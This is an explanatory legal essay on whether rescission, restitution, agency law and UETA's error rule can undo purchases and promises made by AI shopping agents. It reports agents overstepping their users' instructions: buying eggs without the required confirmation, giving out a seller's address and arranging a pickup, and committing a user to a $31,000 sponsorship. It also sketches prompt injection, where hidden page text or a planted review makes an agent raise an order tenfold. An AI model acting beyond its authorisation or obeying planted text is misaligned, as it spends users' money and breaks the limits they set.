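# Can Rescission and Restitution Undo Commitments Made by AI Agents?

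## What would it mean to undo something an AI agent did?

An AI agent is software that takes actions, such as ordering goods, paying for them or negotiating a price, without a person reviewing each one. The person or firm it acts for is its user. Agents sometimes make mistakes, such as ordering ten times the right quantity or buying something the user never asked for. Private law has long had remedies for similar problems between people. Rescission sets a contract aside and returns both sides, as far as possible, to where they stood before it. Restitution makes someone give back a benefit they have no right to keep, or its value. Courts shaped both remedies around people who misread a document or believed a lie, and how well they fit a purchase made by a program is a newer question.

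### Agents that buy and promise

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He wanted only a search, but Operator needed his logins to search the grocery sites, and the logins also let it use the credit cards he had saved there. A few minutes after he walked away from his computer, his phone alerted him to a $31.43 purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and the other $18.24 went to delivery, a priority fee, service fees, a bag and a tip. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before buying anything. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

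The sum is small, but the example already shows much of the difficulty. A shop could in principle take back the carton of eggs, but nobody can undo the courier's trip.

AI agents can make promises for their users as well as purchases. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, an agent that can send e-mails, sell a car and book travel for its user, according to TechCentral's *Meta's new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026). Within weeks Matt Robb, a Toronto man selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, posted screenshots showing that Muse had negotiated a price with a buyer, given out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb had not realized that anyone was coming, and the buyer left without the keyboard after waiting about 20 minutes. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating and that it was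 unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. A later account, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), suggests that it used permissions it already had. Robb had left on a standing setting for Marketplace messages, but expected Muse to ask him again before any visit. A court could release Robb from the sale, but the buyer would still know his address.

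Agents still do very little of the world's buying. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe's total for the same days a year earlier was $40 billion, so the agents' share is roughly 0.05%.

Errors look common among the purchases agents do attempt. Visa told 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips for each agent. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The other 43% include trips where the agent came back with nothing, but many ended in the wrong thing because the agent misread what the shopper wanted or never asked. Visa has a commercial interest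 in these results because it is building payment controls for agents.

But a disappointing purchase is not in itself a legal mistake. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week market in which agents did all the buying and selling for 69 of its employees, and no human approved the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, for belongings that the employees then exchanged in person. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had not obviously disobeyed him, but it had worked from an interview of under ten minutes and made a choice he probably would not have made himself. The law does little for human buyers who merely regret a purchase, and there is no evident reason for it to do more when an agent made the choice.

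Other people can also cause the error on purpose. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked an agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory, as PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts. Undoing those deals would have meant asking for goods back, not money.

### Never made, void, voidable or binding

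Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted, which has provisions for contracts that programs make without human oversight. Anthropic's statement that the policy and legal frameworks for AI agents like these "simply don't exist yet" therefore goes too far for US contracts, though no one has written law with present-day agents in mind. Bridget McCormack, who heads the arbitration body AAA-ICDR, and the law professor David Hoffman expect courts to apply existing doctrines anyway, with costly and unpredictable results, according to a summary of their paper in AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*. If they are right, much will depend on old distinctions, beginning with the one between a contract that fails and one that never existed.

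A contract needs an agreement, usually an offer that the other side has accepted. Sometimes there is no agreement yet. Many online stores, for example, say in their terms that a customer's order is only an offer, which the store accepts when it ships the goods. Until then the store has promised nothing, and the customer can usually withdraw. There may also be no contract with the person named on an order if the order was not theirs. With agents, this raises the problem of attribution, which means deciding whose act an automated act counts as.

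A void contract is an agreement that has no legal effect from the start. The textbook case is an agreement to pay someone to commit a crime. In English law, a contract to sell a particular item is also void if, unknown to the seller, the item had already perished when the parties made the deal. Nobody has to cancel a void contract, but a party who has already handed over money or goods still has to get them back.

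A voidable contract is different, though the two names are easy to confuse. It is a real contract and it binds both sides, but one of them has the right to set it aside. The usual reason is that the other side lied to get it. The person with the right can choose to keep the bargain, and may lose the right by carrying on with the deal after learning the truth or by waiting too long. If she does set the contract aside, the law treats it as though the parties had never made it. That is rescission; lawyers and statutes also call it avoidance. (American lawyers use "rescission" more loosely too, for calling off a contract by consent or because the other side broke it. Neither requires anything to have been wrong with the contract when the parties made it.)

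Finally, someone may have a claim for money even though the contract stands. If a seller delivers faulty goods, the buyer may keep them and claim damages for the difference in value. Or the contract with the seller may be sound, and the buyer may have a claim against someone else, such as the company that supplied a defective agent. Such a claim can leave the buyer no worse off, but it does not undo the sale, and the seller keeps the price.

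Whether a sale is void or voidable matters a great deal once the goods have been resold. Suppose an agent sells its user's $1,000 laptop for $10, and the buyer resells it to a stranger who pays a fair price and suspects nothing. If the first sale was void, the user generally still owns the laptop and can claim it from the stranger. If the first sale was voidable and the resale happened before the user rescinded, the stranger generally keeps the laptop, and the user has to seek money from the first buyer.

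A person who rescinds must ordinarily also give back what she received, or pay for it, which is called counter-restitution. Suppose a buyer pays $500 for a desk and rescinds because the seller lied about its age. The seller must return the $500 as restitution, and the buyer must return the desk as counter-restitution. If she has sawn the legs down to fit her study, she will normally have to make up the lost value.

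Restitution does not always require rescission. Someone who accidentally pays a bill twice can generally recover the second payment, even though there is no second contract to set aside. Buyers also resolve many bad purchases without using either doctrine. They return the goods under the store's return policy or dispute the charge with the card company, which may refund the money without anyone deciding whether there was a valid contract.

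### The people involved

An ordinary sale has a buyer and a seller. An agent's purchase involves more parties, and they tend to know different things. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account. The agent provider, the company that supplies or runs the agent, has a record of the instruction not to buy. The payment service has a record of the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

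The retailer in that story is the counterparty, the person or firm on the other side of the transaction. The counterparty can also be a private buyer, as in Robb's case, or have its own agent, as in Anthropic's market. The user normally has one contract with the counterparty and a separate one with the agent provider, so resolving a question under one contract does not resolve it under the other. Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers often use their terms to disclaim responsibility for what happens between the user and the merchant. However, a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the responsibility on the user.

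The payment company, which may be a bank, a card network or a digital wallet, has its own rules about which charges it will reverse. Those rules may depend on whether the user authorized the agent at all, rather than whether the agent followed instructions. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that several large banks have warned that a user who lets an agent buy may still have to pay if the agent misunderstands. Technical standards help more with proving what the user approved than with deciding who bears the loss. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, creates records that can show the limits a user approved, but Luitel points out that it does not settle who bears the loss.

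Later buyers, like the stranger with the laptop, acquire the goods from someone who got them in the disputed deal. They had no part in the error, but undoing the deal may leave them worse off. There may also be an outsider who caused the error deliberately and cannot be found.

### The cartridge order

Suppose a sole trader wants 100 printer cartridges at $50 each, for a total of $5,000, but the seller receives an order for 1,000, for a total of $50,000. The product and unit price are right, and only the quantity is wrong, with an extra zero. The order carries her name, delivery address and payment details. The extra zero could have come from any of five places, and nothing in the order shows which.

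1. She orders on the seller's website herself, without an agent, and types 1,000 where she meant 100.

2. She uses her own AI agent and mistypes the instruction to it. The agent orders 1,000 cartridges, exactly as she typed.

3. She correctly tells her agent to order 100, and it orders 1,000. Nobody has tampered with anything. Something close to this happened in November 2026 to Matt Smith, an investor whose agent put four cartons of 18 eggs into his grocery cart when his list had no eggs on it. Smith pressed it for a reason, and its reply was "I don't have a good answer", according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*. Smith did check out the cart himself, so he had a chance to catch the error. The sole trader has none, because her agent completes the order without showing it to her.

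4. She correctly tells her agent to order 100. The seller has hidden text on its product page, invisible to a human visitor but legible to a program, instructing any agent that reads it to change the quantity to 1,000. The agent does so. This is prompt injection: text placed where an AI agent will read it, written to make the agent act against its user's instructions.

5. She correctly tells her agent to order 100, and hidden text again makes it order 1,000. This time a stranger planted the text in a customer review on the seller's page. The seller knows nothing about it and takes the order for a genuine one.

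In all five versions, she wants to end up with 100 cartridges and $45,000 back. Rescission would not quite achieve this, because setting aside the whole contract would return her $50,000 but leave her with no cartridges. Whether she can get that much, and from whom, depends on which version is true.

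## Is the user bound by what the agent agreed to?

Rescission sets a contract aside, so it is available only if there is a contract. If the order for 1,000 cartridges does not count as the sole trader's act, she has no contract with the seller to rescind. She can claim her $50,000 back as money the seller had no right to keep, and the seller can claim its cartridges. If the order does count as hers, she owes the price unless she has a legal reason to get out of the contract. A seller who relies on a contract usually has to prove that the buyer made one, while a buyer who wants to rescind usually has to prove that she has grounds to do so.

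There are two main ways to decide whose act the order was. One is to treat the AI agent as a tool, so that whatever it sends counts as the user's act. The other is to apply the rules for human representatives, such as employees and brokers, who can bind someone else only within limits. American statutes are closer to the first approach, though they leave more unresolved than they first appear to.

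### The agent as a tool

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)* (UETA) is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Section 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". A shopping agent that completes an order without showing it to its user easily fits this definition. In the comments included in the official text, the drafters treat an electronic agent as a tool rather than a representative. They reason that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own".

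Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comment, a person's acts include the output of her electronic agent. The order is attributable to her in each of the comment's three examples. In the first, she types her name at the end of an e-mailed purchase order. In the second, her authorized employee types it for her. In the third, her computer issues the order by itself because she programmed it to reorder goods when it receives stock figures within certain parameters.

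Under section 14, programs acting for two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a human can also form one. According to the comment, there can be a contract even if no human intended the particular deal, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

The sole trader therefore cannot escape the order merely by showing that she never saw it, but it does not necessarily bind her. The drafters wanted to give electronic records the same standing as paper and leave the rest of contract law unchanged. Their preface leaves attribution to law outside the Act, and Section 9 has no test of its own for what makes something a person's act. Even when a record is attributed to her, its effect depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and other law.

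The three examples also involve only orders that went right. The employee had authority, and the computer stayed within its parameters. None of them covers a program that orders ten times what its user asked for. The comments also tend to treat the person who programs the machine and the person who uses it as the same, which made sense when a firm set the rules of its own ordering system. The sole trader, however, uses a program that somebody else built. It is reasonable to hold her responsible rather than the builder, since she told the program to make purchases, but the comments do not consider that choice.

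UETA's drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They wrote that if such programs appeared, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent "accordingly, in order to recognize such new capabilities". The remark concerns the definition, so it is more naturally read as keeping autonomous programs within UETA, where section 14 allows them to form contracts, than as permission to stop treating them as tools. It offers no guidance on a program that departs from its instructions.

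The federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) has its own clause on electronic agents, which matters most in New York, the one state without UETA. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. E-SIGN has no test for attribution, so a court has to find one elsewhere.

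UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and then published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law comes closer to an answer and deals directly with software that a third party runs, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, for instance by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Nobody can deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

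It may still be unclear who "uses" a system that one company runs and another person instructs. The guide's answer is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. It lists five factors that may help:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action
- who benefited from the action
- what kind of contract it was, and for what purpose
- what is customary in the trade or between these parties

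In version 3 of the cartridge order, where the trader tells her agent to order 100 and it orders 1,000, most of these factors favor attributing the order to her. She deployed the agent, and the contract is for supplies that her business would receive. Control is more divided, because the provider decides much of how the agent works, but the provider was not trying to buy cartridges. She might object that she used the agent to buy 100, so she did not use it "for that purpose" when it bought 1,000. The rule on unexpected outcomes appears to block this objection. The guide leaves such complaints to other law, including the rules on mistake and an optional provision, Article 8.

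Under the Model Law, attribution only connects the order to a person instead of a machine. It does not determine whether that person must pay or whether she has a claim against the provider.

### The agent as a representative

In the law of agency, a representative acts for another person, called the principal. (The legal term for the representative is "agent", but "representative" is less confusing here.) A representative with actual or apparent authority can bind the principal to a contract.

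Actual authority depends on what the principal told the representative, including what the representative could reasonably take that to cover. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who receives an urgent document at 3 p.m. and is told to get it to an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The employer never mentioned a courier or a budget, but given the urgency, the assistant could reasonably believe the instruction covered FedEx, and so probably had authority to use it. By the same test, OpenAI's Operator would have had no actual authority to buy Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, because he had asked it only to find them.

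Apparent authority rests on what the principal led outsiders to believe. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which calls it ostensible authority, says the principal's words or conduct must have represented to the outsider that the representative had authority, and the outsider must have reasonably relied on this. Suppose a firm gives an employee the title of purchasing manager but privately forbids her to spend more than $5,000. A supplier who does not know about the limit can generally hold the firm to a $20,000 order. The supplier could not do so if a stranger had merely claimed to be the firm's purchasing manager, because the firm would have done nothing to support the claim.

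There is a good reason to protect the supplier. Desai and Riedl point out that principals who could always disown their representatives could keep the profitable deals and reject the rest, so nobody could safely deal with a representative.

Whether any of this applies to software is disputed. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes Restatements that summarize the common law and that American courts often follow. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent (section 1.04, comment e). It takes the tool view, describing programs as "at present" being "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

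Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot be a legal agent, because agency requires both sides to consent and software cannot consent. The law also relies on penalties to deter representatives from exceeding their authority. A person who does so may lose her pay or become personally liable on the deal, but neither prospect deters a program. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law to identify problems that engineers should solve, for example by building limits into the channels through which an AI agent places orders.

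In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes the Restatement's position as the apparent consensus but finds two weaknesses in it. The words "at present" leave room for the rule to change as technology does, and the comment cites only one supporting article, from 2000, without mentioning earlier scholarship on the other side. Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for problems such as vague instructions and conflicts of interest, but does not argue that courts should apply it to AI agents.

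Other scholars do take sides, and Kolt summarizes their positions. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that the law could treat AI agents as "constructive agents" even though they do not meet the usual definition of an agent, as does Lauren Henry Scholz. Kolt also draws on Chopra and White for a possible compromise, in which the case for agency law grows stronger as programs become more autonomous. Shawn Bayern, by contrast, thinks that agency law "needlessly complicates the law's response to unexpected action by algorithms" and would introduce new ambiguities. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, accepts that current agency law is inadequate for AI agents but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

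The objection about consent is weaker for apparent authority, which depends on what the principal showed the outsider and what the outsider reasonably believed, not on whether the representative consented. The Restatement extends apparent authority to an "agent or other actor". A court could apply the same test to an AI agent without deciding that the program is legally an agent.

Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, raises a more serious objection. Agency law releases a principal when the representative goes beyond both actual and apparent authority, on the assumption that the representative can bear the responsibility. A seller can sue a human broker who makes an unauthorized deal, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be a defendant. Unless the provider is liable instead, releasing the user leaves the seller with nobody to claim from.

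### The cartridge order under both views

Under the tool view, the trader in version 3 is bound to buy 1,000 cartridges because the order came from her program, in her name. Her correct instruction makes no difference at this stage. It may help her later, if she asks to be released because of a mistake under UETA's section 10 or ordinary contract law, but until then she owes $50,000.

On the agency view, the program had no actual authority to place the order, because nobody could reasonably take "order 100" as permission to order 1,000. The order can bind the user only if the seller reasonably believed that the program had authority and something the user did caused that belief.

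She did give the program access to her account and her card. If the seller supplies businesses of all sizes and knows nothing else about her, an order for 1,000 cartridges may look ordinary, and she will probably have to honor it. The seller's position is weaker if its records show that she has bought 100 every spring for five years. It is weaker still if the order arrived with a digital record showing that she had approved spending no more than $5,000. A seller who ignored that record could hardly claim to have believed that she had authorized $50,000.

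Records like this could make agency law work better for software than it does for people. Desai and Riedl note that the law cannot require an outsider to know the limits of a human representative's authority, while technical systems can be built to ensure that the outsider does. The record would also protect sellers. If the trader had carelessly approved a $60,000 limit, the seller could cite that limit as a reason to trust the order.

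Apparent authority is an awkward fit, however, because it normally concerns an outsider who knows that he is dealing with a representative. The seller may not know that a program placed the order. If so, it has no belief about anyone's authority and just thinks that the trader ordered 1,000 cartridges. A court might turn instead to estoppel, which can prevent someone from denying a state of affairs that she led another person to rely on. The trader gave her program the means to order in her name, and the seller relied on the resulting order when it shipped the goods.

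The seller may be automated too, so that no one at the company believed anything before the goods left the warehouse. A court would then have to decide whose knowledge counts, and whether to include what the seller's records would have shown if anyone had looked. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it. One suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and put it into operation, but UNCITRAL eventually left the matter to judges.

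So the two views often give the same result, but they differ when the seller had good reason to doubt the order. On the agency view, there would then be no contract to rescind. On the tool view, the trader may still escape the contract, since what the seller knew also matters in the law of mistake, but she would have to establish a mistake and meet the conditions for rescission.

The other versions are fairly easy to resolve. In version 1 she ordered on the website herself, so no agent was involved. In version 2 she typed 1,000 in her instruction, and the program ordered that quantity. A human assistant could reasonably have taken the number at face value and would have had actual authority, so the order binds her on either view. In version 4 the seller planted the hidden text that changed the quantity, so it cannot reasonably have believed that she authorized the result. She is not bound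 on the agency view, but on the tool view she must have the contract set aside. In version 5 a stranger planted the text and the seller is innocent, so the analysis is the same as in version 3.

An American court would probably start with the tool view, which both the Restatement and UETA's comments support. This also seems the fairer starting point when the seller had no reason to be suspicious. The trader chose to use the agent and may have been able to cap its spending or require her approval for its orders. The seller could not see her instruction. Still, because UETA leaves attribution to other law, her lawyer could argue that a court should borrow the limits of apparent authority.

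The choice matters less when the seller uses the AI agent. A shop that puts a sales agent on its own website is telling the public that the agent can make sales, which is strong evidence of apparent authority. Desai and Riedl mention a company founder whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honored them, so the example doesn't show whether the law would have required him to.

### Approving the order afterwards

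A person can also become bound later by ratification, which means approving an act that somebody did on her behalf without authority. The law then generally treats the act as though she had authorized it from the start. She can ratify in words or by conduct, often by keeping the benefit of the deal, but she must know the important facts. If the 1,000 cartridges arrive while the trader is on vacation and sit unopened in her office, she has not ratified the purchase. If she comes back, discovers what happened and sells 600 of them online, she has very likely ratified it.

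It would be risky for her to keep 100 cartridges and send back the other 900. Under the Restatement, ratification has to cover the whole of a transaction, so she cannot approve a tenth of the order and reject the rest. If she starts using the cartridges without the seller's agreement, the seller can argue that she has accepted all 1,000. She would do better to report the error immediately, leave the boxes sealed and offer to buy 100 under a new contract, which the seller may well accept but does not have to.

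If a court treats the agent as a tool, the order already binds the user, so she does not need to ratify it. Behavior that would otherwise count as ratification can still make her lose the right to rescind. Her best course is the same whichever view the court takes.

### A $31,000 sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a case that The New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent messaged people involved in the event and bargained with a Swiss businessman. When Heyneman woke up, it had agreed that he would buy a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay.

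Yao analyzes the case under tort law, which deals with liability for harm, and compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor, because he set the goal and the agent chose the means. A general request for meetings or a speaking slot should not authorize a five-figure commitment. The developer or another supplier of the system may be liable if it let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman might share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

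This is a sensible way to divide the loss between a user and a provider, but it does not establish whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship fee. The contractor comparison does little to answer that question, because although a client is generally not liable for a contractor's negligence, contractors such as lawyers and brokers regularly bind their clients to contracts when they have authority to do so.

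On the tool view, the agreement was Heyneman's own, so he needed a ground for setting it aside. On the agency view, the agent had exceeded its instructions, so the answer depends on what Heyneman had led the businessman to believe. If the messages came from Heyneman's own e-mail account and gave no sign that a program had written them, the businessman had good reason to think Heyneman himself had agreed. If they were signed by an AI assistant, he had little evidence beyond the program's own messages that it could commit Heyneman to $31,000, and it would have been reasonable to check with Heyneman first.

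The organizers threatened to bar Heyneman from the event, which was simpler than suing him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

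## Does UETA's error rule cover an AI agent's mistake?

If the order for 1,000 cartridges counts as the sole trader's own, section 10 of UETA, which deals with errors in electronic records, seems to offer her a way out. The official comments give an example with the same numbers, in which a buyer wants 100 widgets but the seller receives an order for 1,000. The section's wording supports a much narrower right than some writers on AI agents claim. They read it as a general right to reverse an agent's bad purchases.

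She very probably lives somewhere that has the rule. Illinois became the 49th state to adopt UETA in June 2021, according to DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021), and the District of Columbia has it too. New York has its own electronic signatures statute, which Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports does not mention electronic agents. Neither that statute nor the federal E-SIGN Act has an error rule like section 10. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might look to UETA for guidance, but a buyer there has to rely first on the ordinary law of mistake.

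The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* closely follows UETA's model wording, but Maine, Vermont and Michigan each changed a few words that could matter for AI agents.

### What section 10 provides

Section 10 applies to a change or error that occurs "in a transmission between parties to a transaction". In the UETA drafters' widget example, a change occurs if the buyer orders 100 widgets and her computer system turns the number into 1,000, while an error occurs if she types 1,000 by mistake and sends it.

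Paragraph 1 covers both, but only if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting them. Suppose the trader and the seller agree that she will register a maximum quantity and that the seller will check each order against it. She registers 200, but an order for 1,000 arrives and the seller ships it without checking. She can avoid the order because she followed the procedure, the seller did not, and the check would have caught the problem.

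Under the comments, paragraph 1 applies whether a person or a machine was at fault. That makes it the most promising part of section 10 for AI agents, but it requires the parties to have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, and someone who buys once from a website is unlikely to have done so. Payment protocols could make such agreements more common if they commit sellers to checking the limits that buyers have approved.

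Paragraph 2 requires no earlier agreement. It lets an individual avoid the effect of an electronic record that resulted from an error she made "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if the electronic agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. (Article 14 of the UN convention on electronic contracts has a similar rule.) An online store is a typical electronic agent. The drafters were concerned that an automated store might already have shipped the goods, whereas two people can often sort out an error before anyone acts on it.

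The right is not limited to consumers, so the sole trader can use it even though she is buying for her business. If the buyer were a company she had set up, it would be less clear whether the right applied, because UETA defines a "person" to include corporations, but paragraph 2 gives the right to an "individual".

She must also do the following when she learns of the error:

- promptly tell the other side about it, and say that she did not intend to be bound
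- take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if the other side tells her to
- not have used it or received any benefit or value from it

The last condition is strict. The drafters wrote that access to information is already a benefit, so someone who orders a $2,000 market report by mistake cannot open it and then send it back. They also thought a buyer would lose the right if the goods changed in value before she could return them. Sealed printer cartridges should hold their value for a week or two, but concert tickets or shares might not. If the trader opens even one box to get some of the 100 cartridges she wanted, she risks losing the whole right.

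A seller can prevent the right from arising by adding a confirmation step. Comment 5 describes two versions. The seller can show the buyer a screen with all the details before she sends the order, or it can send the details back afterward and wait for her to accept them. Either one is an opportunity to correct the error, so paragraph 2 no longer applies. The paragraph doesn't require the buyer to have read the screen.

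If neither paragraph applies, paragraph 3 leaves the matter to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. Paragraph 4 bars the parties from varying paragraphs 2 and 3 by agreement, so a seller cannot use an "all sales final" clause to remove the right to avoid an error under paragraph 2. Such clauses may still have some effect under paragraph 3, because a court applying it must consider the contract. For example, a term making buyers responsible for their agents' errors might count against the trader if she had to rely on the law of mistake.

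### The cartridge order under section 10

Version 1 fits paragraph 2 best. The trader typed 1,000 herself while dealing with the seller's website, which is another person's electronic agent. The rule still may not help her, because online stores usually show the quantity and the total before the buyer pays. If she clicked past a page showing 1,000 cartridges and $50,000, she has no right under paragraph 2. She might have one if the store let her order with a single click and no review.

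In version 2 she also made a human error, but in an instruction to her own AI agent. She could argue that she was still dealing with the seller's website, only through a program. This argument has some logic because UETA treats the program's acts as hers, and it is probably the best one for applying paragraph 2 to a purchase by an AI agent. She would still have to show that the website gave her no opportunity to correct the error.

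Version 3 is much harder to fit under paragraph 2, because she correctly asked for 100 and the agent ordered 1,000. Comment 4 limits paragraph 2 to human error. It calls an electronic agent's error a "system error", which falls under paragraph 1 if the parties had agreed to a security procedure and under the law of mistake otherwise. She could argue that if the agent's acts are hers, its errors should be too. A court could in theory accept this, since an official comment is not part of the statute, but the statute itself also requires an error "made by the individual".

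Vermont's wording gives her a slightly stronger argument. According to Justia's *Effect of change or error* (2019), it covers an error made by the individual "or on the part of the individual". A lawyer could argue that the extra words cover a mistake by the individual's software, but a cautious drafter could equally have added them to repeat the same point.

The error in version 3 may not even have occurred "in a transmission." Under section 15, a record is sent when it leaves the control of the sender and of anyone sending it on her behalf. By then the agent had written 1,000, and the seller received 1,000. But the widget example treats an alteration by the buyer's own system as a change that section 10 covers. This would matter if the parties had agreed on a security procedure. Without one, the trader must rely on the law of mistake on either view.

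In versions 4 and 5, hidden text made the agent change the quantity. The trader again made no error of her own, so paragraph 2 does not help her, whether the seller or a stranger planted the text. The drafters were solving a narrow problem with online forms and left fraud to the general law. This explains the seemingly strange result that a buyer who pressed a key once too often can have a statutory right that a buyer tricked by the seller lacks.

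### A right to reverse whatever the agent buys?

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10 as letting the customer reverse the purchase if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error, and add that the company behind the agent cannot remove this right with a disclaimer. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view but says the right exists "even if the user made the error". This misreads paragraph 2, which grants the right only if the user made the error.

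Stern and Greenwood's article appears on the website of Stanford's CodeX center, where Greenwood leads a project on AI agents that make transactions. One of the project's hypotheses is that existing laws such as UETA can "easily" address many of the problems agents create. Stanford Law School's *Agentic GenAI Transaction Systems* notes that neither CodeX nor the university endorses the project, so the broader reading should not be taken as Stanford's position.

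In one example from the law firm Proskauer, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium dog food" and gets 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The firm concludes only that section 10 "may be relevant" to such misunderstandings.

The broader reading is mainly advice that companies supplying agents should let users check a purchase before it becomes final. That is good advice, but the reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2 as an account of the user's rights against a seller. Under that paragraph, the user must have dealt with the electronic agent of "another person" and must then notify "the other person", who received the electronic record and supplied the goods that she has to return. In the cartridge order, that person can only be the seller, because the agent provider did not supply the cartridges and has no claim to get them back.

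"Other person" would have to mean the provider at the start of the paragraph and the seller by the end. Treating the shopping agent as the user's own doesn't help either, because then it is not another person's agent.

Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (1999) avoids part of this difficulty by referring to the electronic agent "of a person" rather than "of another person". Taken literally, that could include the user's own agent, so version 2 might qualify there without any argument about dealing with the website through a program. Version 3 would still fail because no human made an error. Maine also probably didn't mean to create a major new right by changing one word.

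The broader reading would be hard on sellers, too. The drafters wanted to give businesses that sell through machines a reason to build in safeguards. A seller can add a confirmation page to its own website, but it cannot redesign another company's shopping agent, so it could do everything the drafters wanted and still lose the sale. Paragraph 4 would also stop it from contracting out of the risk. The agent's provider could have prevented the error most easily, yet it would bear none of the loss unless someone had a separate claim against it.

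The seller would at least get its goods back promptly and unused, so the cost might be no more than shipping and handling. Sellers who welcome orders from agents could treat that as a cost of doing business, much as they already do with returns. A legislature writing a new rule might find this argument persuasive, but the argument does not change whose electronic agent paragraph 2 refers to.

If users could cancel whenever their agents got something wrong, sellers could not rely on an agent's purchase until the user had looked at it. Stern and Greenwood ask whether any agent's purchase would be final before the user had a chance to review it, and how long she should get. They describe the legal and practical implications as "largely untested".

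Paragraph 2 works much better when the seller runs the AI agent. Suppose a customer ordering through a store's chatbot types 1,000 when she means 100, and the chatbot charges her card immediately. She made a human error in dealing with the seller's electronic agent, so she can avoid the order if she meets the other conditions. But if she typed 100 and the chatbot recorded 1,000, that would be a system error and paragraph 2 would not apply.

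Some services fall in between. The Future of Privacy Forum describes Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, which sends a customer's payment and address details to outside merchants so that she can buy their goods without leaving Amazon. The customer deals with Amazon's agent but buys from an outside merchant. To use the error rule, she would have to persuade a court that Amazon was running the agent on the merchant's behalf, which would depend on the arrangement between the two companies.

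### A confirmation that only software sees

Now suppose the seller's website does show a page with 1,000 cartridges and a total of $50,000, but only the trader's AI agent loads it. Paragraph 2 does not specify who must have the opportunity to correct the error. In both of the drafters' examples in comment 5, a human looks at the details and approves them. The trader can use those examples to argue that she had no opportunity to correct the error, because nobody showed her the page.

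A court would probably side with a seller who runs an ordinary website. The seller offered the trader's agent the same page it offers every customer, and may not have known that the visitor was a program. The trader chose an agent that buys without checking with her. Her argument in version 2 is also awkward, because she has to claim that her agent's visit to the website was her own dealing with the seller, but that what the agent saw there was not shown to her. She has a better case if the seller built an ordering channel for programs without a confirmation step, since neither she nor her agent then had a chance to correct the order.

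Showing the confirmation page to the agent would not have helped much in version 2, where paragraph 2 might apply. The agent had an instruction to buy 1,000 and the page showed 1,000, so there was no discrepancy to notice. The page would have been useful in version 3, where paragraph 2 does not apply, because the agent could have compared it with her instruction to buy 100.

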